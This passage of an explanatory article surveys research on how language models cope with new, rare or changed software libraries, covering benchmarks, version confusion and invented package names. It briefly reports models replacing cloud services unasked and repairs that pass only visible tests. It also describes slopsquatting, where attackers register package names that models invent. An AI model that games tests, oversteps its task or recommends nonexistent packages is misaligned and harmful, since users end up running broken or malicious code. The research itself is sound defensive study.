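# How language models handle unfamiliar software libraries

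## What makes a library unfamiliar to a language model?

A software library is ready-made code that other programs can use. For example, NumPy does arithmetic on large tables of numbers, and seaborn draws statistical charts when a program calls its functions. A library's application programming interface, or API, is the set of functions, classes and parameters through which programs use it, though programmers also call a single function "an API". A function's signature is its name and its parameters, including their order and defaults. A parameter written as `width=0.8` takes the value 0.8 unless the caller supplies another. A call that passes a parameter the function doesn't have usually crashes.

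Libraries change, too. A new version can add functions, rename parameters or alter defaults. Maintainers often deprecate the old form first, which means that it still works for a while, typically with a warning, so that users have time to rewrite their code, though many are slow to do so. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, parsed about 70,000 files in which public Python projects list the libraries they need. For PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three widely used scientific libraries, the versions in use spanned nearly the whole release history, and many projects depended on versions several years old. Across the nine or ten versions of each library that the team covered, between 33% and 71% of the functions it tracked had appeared, disappeared or changed their signature.

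Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a lot of code, most of which calls libraries. A library, or a version of one, is unfamiliar to a model if the model's training data included little or nothing about it.

### How a model comes to know an API

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers inside it) to make the right fragment slightly more probable. If thousands of files call a charting function with a parameter named `bw`, the model learns to predict `bw` at that point in the call. The knowledge stored in the weights is called parametric knowledge, as opposed to information in the prompt, the text the model receives for the task at hand.

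A model's knowledge of a library is uneven, since its training data may include one function in a million files and a neighbouring function in only three. That knowledge also isn't tied to particular versions because, as Cipollone and colleagues point out, code and documentation from many versions go into a single set of weights, and nothing in the training procedure keeps the versions apart.

Unfamiliar libraries were a problem for language models before today's assistants. Washio and Miyao (2022), in *Code Generation for Unknown Libraries via Reading API Documentations*, re-sorted a collection of short Python snippets, each paired with an English request, so that a model trained only on Python's built-in functions was tested on requests that needed outside libraries. In 83% of the development examples, the correct snippet contained a name that appeared in neither the training snippets nor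 the request, compared with 14% under an ordinary random split. The standard model of the time produced none of these names because it could only choose from a fixed list. Current models assemble names from smaller fragments, so they can write any name, including ones that don't exist. When they don't know a library, they therefore tend to guess a plausible name, which is harder to notice than a missing one.

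### Four ways to be unfamiliar

The most obvious case is a library released after the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving model-written code, lists cutoffs from June 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to June 2026 for Anthropic's current models. The cutoff isn't always one clear date. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has two, September 2025 for its main training and May 2026 for the training that followed, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot state none in the sources the review examined. A library released shortly before the cutoff may also be unfamiliar, because few people had written code with it by then.

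A private library is one that an organisation uses internally and that never appears in public code, so a later training cutoff will not make it familiar to the model. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) adds that such libraries often embody an organisation's own abstractions, data structures and conventions, so besides learning the names, the model has to work out how the organisation's concepts map onto the task.

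A public library can also be unfamiliar because so few projects use it that models learn little about it in training. The same is true of rarely used parts of popular libraries. When the models that Cipollone and colleagues tested failed to recall the right function in PyTorch, NumPy or SciPy, they tended to use common functions that exist in most versions instead.

The fourth case is a library that the model knows in an older form, and seaborn is an example. A violin plot shows how values are distributed within each group of data, as a smooth shape that is wide where values are common. The bandwidth controls how smooth the shape is. Seaborn's documentation for version 0.12 lists one bandwidth parameter for the violin-plot function, `bw`, which defaults to `'scott'` (a standard rule for choosing a bandwidth from the data). According to seaborn's *v0.13.0 (September 2023)* release notes, that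 version deprecated `bw` in favour of `bw_method`, which picks the rule, and `bw_adjust`, which scales the result.

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, gave a number of models the task of writing a violin-plot function for seaborn 0.13.0 with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote this:

`sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)`

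The test failed it for using `bw`, which seaborn's current documentation still lists but marks as deprecated. The old call probably draws the wrong chart as well. A number passed as `bw` replaces the factor from Scott's rule, so 1.5 makes the kernel, the bump the function places on each data point, one and a half standard deviations wide. Passing `bw_adjust=1.5` multiplies that factor instead. For a group of 100 points, Scott's rule gives 100 to the power −1/5, or about 0.4, so the product is about 0.6. The old call therefore smooths the data two and a half times as much.

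This is an anachronistic error, a call that is correct for a different version of the library than the one requested. Misra and colleagues chose versions that fell within the training data of most models they tested, to see whether a model that had seen several versions could write code for the one requested. The best models of mid-2025 solved about half the problems. Seaborn 0.13.0 only just falls within gpt-4o-mini's training period. It came out in September 2023, and OpenAI gives the model's knowledge cutoff as October 2023, so there were years of public code using the old form and at most a few weeks of code using the new one.

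In the first three cases, the model lacks facts, and the remedy is to supply them. In the fourth, it has outdated facts that new information has to override. There is also usually no sign that anything is wrong. For example, seaborn's categorical plots used to give each box its own colour by default, but version 0.13.0 draws them all in one colour unless the caller assigns a variable to colour. Code written from memory of the old version runs without error but produces a different picture.

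Real upgrades usually add some functions and change others. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared library releases from before December 2023 with recent ones, and built test tasks around functions that were new or had a changed signature. All 111 functions in its main test set for fastmcp, a library for AI agents' tools, were new because fastmcp had no release before that date. For SciPy, 66 of 89 were old functions with a changed signature.

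### How new knowledge reaches a model

A model can get information about an unfamiliar library in four ways. First, someone can put documentation into the prompt. This is called oracle documentation when an experimenter supplies documentation of exactly the APIs that a task needs. Second, a retrieval program can automatically search a store of documentation for passages that seem relevant and add them to the prompt. Third, developers can change the model's weights through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples), continued pretraining (further training on raw code or text, as in the model's first training) or knowledge editing (a targeted change meant to alter one fact). Fourth, the model can work in steps as an agent, using tools such as file search, a shell and test runs. The program that provides these tools and runs the model is called a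 harness.

How well each approach suits a library depends on why the library is unfamiliar. *Learning from Execution* (2026) describes further training on private libraries as often impractical, because an organisation has too few examples and its APIs keep changing. Putting documentation in the prompt is limited by the quality of that documentation, and even well-known libraries have gaps in theirs. Cipollone and colleagues noticed that `torch.Size`, part of PyTorch since its earliest releases, was missing from the official documentation until July 2024.

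Outdated knowledge may be a particular problem for agents. Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent looks something up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, and that a model with outdated knowledge will not detect one. The worry is reasonable, but they ran their models without tools, so they did not test it on agents. An agent that runs its code and reads the warnings would have some chance of catching `bw`, but much less chance of catching the colours.

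### How researchers measure the skill

Researchers usually write a task, let the model answer, and run the answer against tests that the model hasn't seen. The most common score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model's first answer solves. Misra and colleagues tested models this way on 328 hand-written problems across 26 Python libraries. They installed the requested version of each library, so a call from the wrong version tends to fail as it would in a real project.

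Many experiments use masked calls, in which researchers remove a library call from a working program and have the model fill the gap. Cipollone and colleagues score some of these without running any code, by checking whether the model named the same function as the original program. This takes little enough computation to use on tens of thousands of cases, but it penalizes the model for choosing a different function that would have worked equally well.

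Running the code has the opposite weakness, because a model can pass a test by writing the functionality by hand instead of calling the library as asked. The resulting code may be good, but passing this way is little evidence that the model can use the library. Liu and colleagues therefore wrap the target function in a monitor. An answer passes only if it runs without error, calls the target function, and makes the calls that the reference solution makes, with calls compared by their return values where possible. They don't compare the program's final output, and they acknowledge that their checks may reject valid alternatives.

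That last concession matters more than it sounds, as one of the tasks shows. The task requires a particular kind of audio filter, and the surrounding code imports only PyTorch. To pass, the model must call `kaiser_sinc_filter1d`, a function deep inside diffusers, a library for image and audio generation. Neither the description nor the surrounding code mentions diffusers, so a competent programmer would probably write the filter in PyTorch and fail. The design works well for its main purpose, which is measuring how much documentation helps a model that has it, but it will overcount what a model doesn't know unaided.

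### Why benchmarks age

Whether a library is unfamiliar depends on the model, so a test of unfamiliarity becomes outdated as new models are trained. The `bw_adjust` parameter of seaborn's violin plots was at most a few weeks old at gpt-4o-mini's training cutoff. It is now more than three years old, and a model trained in 2026 could have many examples of it in its data.

Liu and colleagues started from a pool of functions that were new or changed after December 2023. For each of six small open models, they measured the share of tasks involving a function newer than the model's cutoff, or newer than its release if the developers had stated no cutoff. The share was 99.3% for OpenCoder-8B, which has data up to December 2023, 69.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, released in September 2024, and 48.2% for Seed-Coder-8B, released in June 2025. Judged by date alone, about half of the benchmark was no longer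 new for a model released eighteen months after December 2023.

Release dates are only an indirect measure of novelty, so Liu and colleagues also tested it directly. Each model got three attempts at each task without documentation, and they kept the task for that model only if all three failed. Of 2,329 candidate tasks, OpenCoder-8B failed 2,176 and the younger Seed-Coder-8B failed 2,137, which is hardly any improvement. Perhaps the younger model's training data ended well before its release, or held too little code that used these functions. The diffusers example suggests another reason, that some of the tasks are close to impossible without a hint, however much a model has read. Whatever the reason, a function's release date is a poor guide to whether a small model can use it. Release dates may matter more for the largest current models, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

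*Beyond Passing Tests* also notes that a mid-2026 cutoff leaves date-based tests with only a few months of tasks. Older benchmarks have more tasks, but models may have memorised them. The review cites a measurement on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports from open-source projects. Given only the text of a report, models named the faulty file with up to 76% accuracy, compared with up to 53% for other projects.

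Liu and colleagues address this by making the benchmark repeatable. Anyone can rerun the three-attempt filter on a new model or rebuild the whole pool from later library versions. But each model then gets its own test, so the scores can't be compared directly. To compare their six models, they had to use only the 1,405 tasks that survived the filter for all six.

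## How much worse do models do on rare and new libraries, and how do they go wrong?

Models do much worse on libraries they have seen little of. The drop is largest when the programming language is also new, and the model has to guess the grammar as well as the function names. In a 2024 test that used only Python, the strongest model's success rate still fell by more than half between common and rare functions.

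### New languages

Gleam and MoonBit are young programming languages with little public code. Gleam's first stable version came out in March 2024, and the MoonBit compiler became available that December. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated three sets of short programming exercises into both languages and tested four models on them, none of them current: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder and Qwen 3. Each prompt gave a function's description and signature, and the model had to write the body. The table shows pass@1 on the hardest set, averaged over ten runs, and the number of public GitHub repositories in each language in July 2025.

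| Language | Repositories | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78% | 89% | 71% | 70% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59% | 86% | 73% | 65% |
| R | 981,000 | 55% | 80% | 48% | 40% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54% | 84% | 32% | 27% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52% | 73% | 48% | 45% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32% | 52% | 33% | 28% |
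| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Python has about a thousand times as many repositories as Racket, and the models scored 37 to 45 percentage points lower on Racket. Racket has only about eight times as many repositories as Gleam, but the models scored almost zero on Gleam. The gap between Racket and Gleam was wider when the models were trained, because most of the Gleam code appeared later. Before March 2024, the latest training cutoff that the developers state for any of the four models, GitHub had 560 Gleam repositories and 7 MoonBit repositories.

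Popularity doesn't fully explain the order. R has nearly twice as many repositories as Lua, but the models did better in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons (four models on three sets of exercises). The exception is o3-mini on the hardest set. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its resemblance to Python. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The bottom two rows also reflect the new languages' unfamiliar syntax. About two thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit, and up to 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam, were syntax errors. In the older languages, syntax errors typically made up less than 10% of failures, although they reached about 30% in Java. A program with a syntax error fails every test, whatever the model has learned about the functions it needs. Code that calls a new Python library uses syntax the model already knows, so 1% is far too pessimistic an estimate for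 an unfamiliar library in a familiar language.

On the two easier sets, the models solved between 5% and 20% of the exercises in the new languages. One MoonBit exercise is to compute the volume of a cube given its side length. Knowing a similar language is enough to solve it, because the answer, `return l * l * l;`, is the same in Java, and the prompt includes the signature, which contains the part peculiar to MoonBit. Similarity to known languages quickly becomes insufficient as tasks get harder.

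### Common and rare functions in one language

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) separated the effect of scarce training data from that of unfamiliar syntax by testing models only on Python and comparing APIs by how often they appear in public code. Its 622 tasks called Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. Each prompt contained the imports, the variables and a comment describing the next step, and stopped just before the call. The paper classed an API as rare if it occurred at most 10 times in The Stack v2, a large open collection of code for training models, and as common if it occurred more than 100 times. A call was valid if its name and arguments matched the correct function's signature.

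The May 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote valid calls for 94% of common APIs, 79% of those in between and 39% of rare ones. Rare APIs might also be harder for other reasons, such as taking more arguments, so Jain and colleagues tried to limit this effect by choosing APIs of varied complexity within each group.

GPT-4o's large advantage in general programming helped it very little on rare cloud APIs, where the task depended on knowing one particular name and its arguments. On HumanEval, a standard set of small programming exercises, GPT-4o solved 90% and DeepSeekCoder-33B, an open model, solved 52%. On the rare cloud APIs, GPT-4o wrote valid calls 39% of the time and DeepSeekCoder-33B 35%.

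Jain and colleagues then added retrieval. The model first wrote a call, a search program used that call to look up the documentation of a similar API, and the model answered again with the documentation in its prompt. They deliberately set the search to find the right API only half the time. GPT-4o's valid calls rose from 39% to 48% on rare APIs, but fell from 94% to 55% on common ones. A model that copied whatever page it received would score about 50%, so GPT-4o seems to have let the wrong page override a correct call. For StarCoder2-3B, a small open model, retrieval hurt performance on common APIs unless the search found the right page more than 80% of the time. The experiment used 2024 models and a deliberately poor search, but it shows why retrieval can help with one function and hurt with another.

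Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries*, tested 17 models on two little-known scientific libraries: ParShift, which analyses turn-taking in conversations, and pyclugen, which generates artificial data that falls into clusters. The study mostly measured how well the models could read documentation, because every prompt contained the library's docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside the source code. Both libraries had been public since 2023, so some models may have seen them in training.

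Even when given the documentation, the models succeeded in only 30 of 102 runs on each library. GPT-4.1 succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Of the ten smaller models that the team ran on its own machines, only Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, ever succeeded. Six runs per model and task are too few to rank the models that fell between GPT-4.1 and those that always failed.

On ParShift, 52 runs crashed because the code misused the library, often by accessing data fields that don't exist. The documentation was partly to blame. Fachada and colleagues had trouble with it while writing the prompt, and they plan to improve it. On pyclugen, only 7 runs crashed through misuse of that obscure library, while 46 crashed through misuse of well-known ones, mainly scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library whose documentation was not in the prompt. Seven models account for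 42 of the 46, and the code of all seven imported `GaussianMixture` from scikit-learn's `cluster` module instead of `mixture`. These counts somewhat understate misuse of pyclugen, since a program that crashes on an import never reaches its later calls. Still, the weaker models made errors even with a popular library.

### What models write instead

Jain and colleagues found that invalid calls came mainly from functions that don't exist, from the right function with wrong arguments, and from real functions that do something else. The inventions are rarely random. `GaussianMixture` is a method for finding clusters, and scikit-learn keeps most such methods in `cluster`, so a programmer working from memory could easily try the same wrong import. A model may also apply one library's naming habits to another, and the result looks right to anyone who doesn't know the second library. Where the model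 has learned an older version, its guess is an outdated call, like the seaborn one with `bw`.

Some failures cause no crash, such as bypassing, where the model writes the functionality by hand instead of calling the library. The cloud tasks couldn't detect bypassing because each prompt ended partway through a call, so the model could only complete that call.

Models can also write code for tasks the library doesn't support. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, give the example of NetsPresso, a tool for shrinking neural networks so that they run on smaller hardware. When a user asked for a web page built with the NetsPresso API, the model wrote plausible code for one. Beginners are especially likely to meet this failure, because they often ask for things a library doesn't do, and they are the least able to spot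 it.

### Packages that don't exist

Developers publish a library as a package, which others can install with a single command. Most Python packages are in a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages are in one called npm. Anyone can upload a package to these registries. Models sometimes recommend packages that aren't in either registry.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They took questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, added tasks that a model had written from the descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. They extracted package names from install commands and also asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were not in the package registries, including 205,474 distinct invented names. The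 average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. For Python, every model invented more names when the question or package had become popular within the previous year.

An attacker can register a package name that a model has invented and put malicious code behind it. A user who trusts the model's install command then runs that code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. Checking that the package exists doesn't protect the user once the attacker has created it. The attack depends on the model inventing the same name again, which it often does. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

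Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names. The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59%, so the best rate had not visibly improved in two years. The open model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, did as well as the closed ones, at 4.8%. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov counted names in install commands and import statements, and did not ask the models for lists. The newer models may also have trained on the prompts, which had been public since January 2025, and this would make their rates look better than they are. None of the models could search a package registry, as an agent can.

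Small models still invent package names at the old rates. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, including a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, invented an average of 24.7% of the Python package names they gave, and 11.5% when they received retrieved information.

Invented package names can be miscounted because an import statement may use a different name from the package. PyYAML, for example, is imported as `yaml`. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some correct imports as inventions. Removing those correct imports from the count and checking every name against the live registries lowered each model's invention rate by about a fifth.

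After that correction, 104 names remained that all five models had invented, and about half of them were one character away from a real package. An attacker who registers such a name could reach the users of several AI companies at once. This seems rare so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had appeared in a registry about six months later, and one of those is known to have carried malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

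### A preference for popular libraries

In the experiments above, the task usually dictated the library, but in ordinary use people often leave the choice to the model. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models, the newest from 2024, 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. All eight favored NumPy, pandas (for tables of data) and Matplotlib (for charts). Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. In up to 45% of the tasks where a model imported NumPy, the reference solution didn't use it. The prompt asked for an external library, which may have encouraged this, but the pattern held when the researchers varied the wording.

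The models rarely chose newer libraries over established competitors. They used pandas in 58% of the tasks and never used Polars, a 2020 library with similar functions that was gaining GitHub stars (bookmarks) twice as fast. When asked to start a web server project, they chose Flask, from 2010, in 88% of responses and FastAPI, from 2018, in 9%. When asked separately to rank the best libraries for five kinds of project, they gave rankings that significantly matched the libraries in their code in only 9 of 40 cases.

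Choosing pandas over Polars isn't an error. Stars are a weak measure of quality, and the results on cloud APIs suggest that code calling the better-known library is more likely to run. But the preference hides part of the problem, because a model that always picks pandas never misuses Polars. A user who wants the newer library has to ask for it by name, and will then see higher error rates. The habit may also affect existing code. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites earlier work that found models can replace the cloud services in existing code without being asked.

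Some researchers worry about a loop in which popular tools get better help from AI, attract more users, and supply more training data. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, compared nine programming languages on 3,011 exercises, and several web frameworks (ready-made foundations for websites) on larger projects. AI-generated code succeeded markedly more often in the mainstream languages and frameworks. They didn't measure whether developers change tools as a result, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of AI from the popularity these tools already had. Twist and colleagues cite early evidence that coding agents working in existing projects use a wider range of libraries than models answering a single prompt, which would weaken the loop.

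### Do models show that they are unsure?

An invented call looks just like a real one, so a user can't tell which it is by reading the code. Asking again doesn't help much, because many invented package names come back every time. There is some evidence, though, that models have more information than their code shows. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mixture of real and invented package names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and a DeepSeek model identified their own inventions with more than 75% accuracy, while CodeLlama classified almost every name as valid.

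Jain and colleagues instead measured a model's confidence in a call by the lowest probability it assigned to any fragment of text in the function's name. Across several models, calls with lower confidence were more likely to be wrong. They then ran a search only if the confidence fell below 0.8 or the function wasn't in their index of real APIs. With GPT-4o, the search ran for 3% of the common APIs and 51% of the rare ones. The share of valid calls rose from 39% to 55% for rare APIs and didn't fall for common ones.

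The check still missed errors in at least a tenth of the rare calls, since GPT-4o's first answer was wrong on 61% of the rare APIs and the search ran on only 51%. In those cases the model had written a real function's name with high confidence, but had chosen the wrong function or given it the wrong arguments.

Models did worse at recognising that a request was impossible. Kim and colleagues assembled 1,016 requests, each with descriptions of three functions from private, modified or little-used libraries, and asked models whether the descriptions were enough to fulfil all of the request, part of it or none. GPT-3.5 and two small open models scored between 31% and 37%, where random guessing would score 33%. Fine-tuning on about 6,500 examples brought the best of them to 46.7%. Because 492 of the requests were impossible, answering "none" every time would have scored 48%. The models in all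 three experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones may well do better.

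## Can a model tell the versions of a library apart?

Models can only partly tell the versions of a library apart. They handle the stable parts of a library better than the parts that change, and naming the version in the prompt helps little. The strongest models tested in the first half of 2026 scored about six points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on functions that had stayed the same. The leading models of 2025 failed about half the time on problems built around breaking changes.

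### Why versions blur

PyTorch has had at least three names for its least-squares function, which fits a line or surface to data. `torch.lstsq` replaced `torch.gels` in August 2019, and `torch.linalg.lstsq` replaced `torch.lstsq` in June 2021. The old names survive in public code because most projects never rewrite their calls. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which developers eventually updated only 22% of outdated calls.

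Projects usually record a library's version in a separate file, if they record it at all, so a model trained on their code can learn to predict `torch.lstsq` without learning which releases of PyTorch have it. It can still learn which code tends to surround each call.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the preceding code affects whether a model uses an outdated function. They collected 145 pairs of an outdated function and its replacement from eight Python libraries, then found 9,022 pieces of public code that called an outdated function and 19,103 that called a replacement. They cut each piece off just before the call and had seven models write the next line. Most answers used neither function. Among the rest, 25% to 38% used the outdated function, depending on the model. But that rate was 70% to 90% where the original programmer had used the outdated function, and 9% to 18% where the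 programmer had used the replacement.

None of these models is newer than early 2024, and not every outdated call was a mistake, because the prompts didn't state a version and the old call may be the right one in an old project. The result does show that models inferred a style from the nearby code and continued it. This works well in an old project that still runs on old libraries, but badly after someone upgrades the libraries without updating the code.

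### Functions that change and functions that don't

Cipollone and colleagues built LibEvoBench to measure what models know about individual versions. It covers ten versions each of PyTorch and NumPy and nine of SciPy. They call a function stable if its signature is the same in all the covered versions, and evolving if it appeared, disappeared or changed its signature along the way. About 124,000 test items fall into three tasks:

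- In API calling, the model fills in a call that the researchers removed from a real project. They know which version the project used from its list of required libraries.
- In API identification, the model gets a module, a version and a description, and names the function. One item gives `scipy.fft`, version 1.7 and a description of the inverse fast Hankel transform. The answer is `ifht`.
- In signature recall, the model gets a function's full name and a version, and writes out the signature from memory.

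The team tested thirteen models without tools and, in the main runs, without extended reasoning. The table shows the average score over the tasks for seven of them. The last column is a composite, the Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS).

| Model | Stable | Evolving | Gap | SEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
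| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |

For each library, task and version, the composite first combines the stable score S and the evolving score E into B = 2SE / (S + E), which is high only if both are high. It then averages over versions and subtracts two penalties:

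SEUS = average of [ mean(B) − 0.5 × std(E) − 0.5 × A ]

Here std(E) is the standard deviation of the evolving score across versions, A is the share of anachronistic answers on evolving functions, and the outer average is over libraries and tasks. For GPT-5.4, B is about 89 and the penalties are 2.0 and 1.0, which gives about 86. The model ranks above GPT-5.5 because its scores vary less from version to version. The weight of 0.5 is arbitrary, but using any value between 0 and 1 hardly changed the ranking.

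Cipollone and colleagues call the gap structural, and the table partly supports them. The gap fell by more than half between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, which is some evidence against their view. But the newer model lost fewer points on both stable and evolving functions, and both models lost about 1.7 times as many points on evolving functions as on stable ones.

The gap is also wider for newer versions. On PyTorch, GPT-5.1 trailed by 7.5 points on the oldest release and 24.8 on the newest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 trailed by 5.6 and 11.5. Extended reasoning raised the scores, but GPT-5.1's gap still grew from 5.2 to 21.7 points. The pattern also held across model sizes, as the scores of three Qwen3.5 models with 35 to 397 billion parameters declined almost in parallel. The same effect appeared in Django, Transformers and aiohttp.

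Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code for each version existed by the time of training. That seems right, and it means that much of the gap is the rarity problem that Jain and colleagues measured on cloud APIs, since a function from the latest release has had little time to appear in anyone's code, while a stable function has been around for the whole period. The newest versions' closeness to the models' training cutoffs can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all have cutoffs later than every version in the test, and their gaps still grew.

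### How much of the error is confusion between versions?

LibEvoBench records every function and parameter in every version it covers, so a program can sort wrong answers by looking them up. An answer is unknown if the name never existed in any of these versions. It is invalid if the function exists in the requested version but isn't the one the task needed. It is anachronistic if it exists only in other versions.

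Models rarely named a function from another version of the library, doing so in at most 2.5% of answers for any model and library. When GPT-5.1 had to identify PyTorch functions that had changed, it answered correctly in 54.8% of cases, invented a function in 34.2%, chose the wrong real function in 10.0% and named a function from another version in 0.4%. GPT-5.5 answered correctly in 84.3% and invented a function in 6.7%. Cipollone and colleagues' conclusion that models mostly confuse real functions and seldom invent them holds for the best models and for NumPy, but on PyTorch and SciPy several weaker models invented names far more often than they confused real ones.

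Models confuse versions more often when they write parameters. When GPT-5.1 wrote out PyTorch signatures that had changed, 12.2% of its parameters belonged to another version and 26.3% to no version. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.3% and 6.5%. Some of the parameters that belonged to no version may still be valid, because a Python function can accept parameters that its signature doesn't list. The problem is much smaller in ordinary calls. When the models wrote calls to functions whose signatures had changed, only 0.6% to 2.6% of their parameters belonged to another version. A programmer rarely needs every parameter, so a model can leave out those it is likely to get wrong.

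So for these three very popular libraries, calls like the seaborn one with `bw` account for a small part of the failures. Most happen because models haven't learned the newer functions well and use something else.

### Does stating the version help?

The API-calling task comes in several forms, each adding more information. Adding a description of the missing function, with its name blanked out, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points for every model. Adding the required version as well made no measurable difference. On PyTorch functions that had changed, GPT-5.1 gained 1.2 points from being told the version, Gemini 3 Flash gained 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.1. With extended reasoning, the gains were 2.5, 2.8 and 1.7 points.

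This is good evidence that stating a version number does little to help models choose the right function. The number can't help a model that doesn't know what changed, whereas a prompt that describes the change gives it that information. But models rarely named functions from other versions to begin with, so there were few errors for the version number to prevent. Anachronistic errors are more common in the parameter tasks, but those prompts always state the version, so we can't tell from them how much worse models would do without it.

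Some of the removed calls may also have been in the models' training data, because they come from public projects. Cipollone and colleagues argue that memorisation can't explain the results, partly because it would produce equal scores for all versions. That argument is weak, since newer versions appear in fewer public files and so leave less to memorise. Their better argument is that the description raised scores by 10 to 20 points, and a model that had memorised the code wouldn't need it. Any overlap would still overstate how well models do on a new project. It isn't a flaw for signature recall, because that task measures memory.

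### Running the code on the requested version

LibEvoBench checks names, while GitChameleon 2.0 runs the code that models write. Misra and colleagues drew its 328 problems from documented breaking changes, mostly in versions released between 2021 and 2023, and every prompt states the version. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1 solved between 48% and 51% of the problems on the first attempt. Gemini 3 Flash, added in 2026, solved 55.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, solved 43.6%.

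These scores are far lower than LibEvoBench's, as one would expect from problems chosen because something broke. Half of the problems failed, but not all of those failures came from using the wrong version, since the models also make ordinary mistakes. There are no human scores for comparison, and a programmer without documentation might do no better. General coding ability is a poor guide to the results. Across a dozen models, scores correlated at 0.675 with SWE-bench, the benchmark of real bug reports, and at only 0.13 with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles.

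Models scored highest, at 55% to 65%, on problems where a function kept its name but changed its behaviour, and lowest, at 25% to 50%, on problems that needed a feature new in that version. This again looks more like missing knowledge than confusion between two things the model knows. Prompting models to reason step by step helped some and hurt others, raising o3-mini from 45.1% to 50.9% and lowering o1 from 51.2% to 41.2%.

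Error messages helped much more. In the self-debugging runs, a model whose first answer failed received the error from a short visible test, along with its own explanation of its code, and tried again. Answers were scored on a separate set of hidden tests. Scores rose from 48.5% to 63.4% for GPT-4.1, from 48.8% to 65.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 44.2% to 68.0% for GPT-4.1-mini. The models could therefore fix many of their mistakes when given feedback.

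However, the size of these gains depends on how much of the answer the test reveals. In the seaborn problem, the failed check reports that the code should use `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead of `bw`, which is most of the answer. Some repairs also passed only the visible test. GPT-4.1 did about equally well on the visible and hidden tests before self-debugging, but scored 13 points higher on the visible ones afterward. Developers who ask for new code seldom already have a test like this.

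Agents that could search the web scored higher in eight of nine combinations of model and search tool when they also had a sandbox, a safe place to run code with the right libraries installed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the DuckDuckGo search engine rose from 41.7% to 55.3%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro with Perplexity fell slightly. Search without a sandbox could lower scores. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems with a single answer and no tools, but only 24% to 34% as an agent that could search and not run code.

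Commercial coding assistants all had internet access and could run commands, but these tools helped less than one might expect. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 48.8% when given the full problem, the same as the model alone. Two other assistants, Goose and Cline, reached about 55% with GPT-4.1. These products and models date from 2025, and coding assistants have improved a lot since.

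### Three versions of a quantum library

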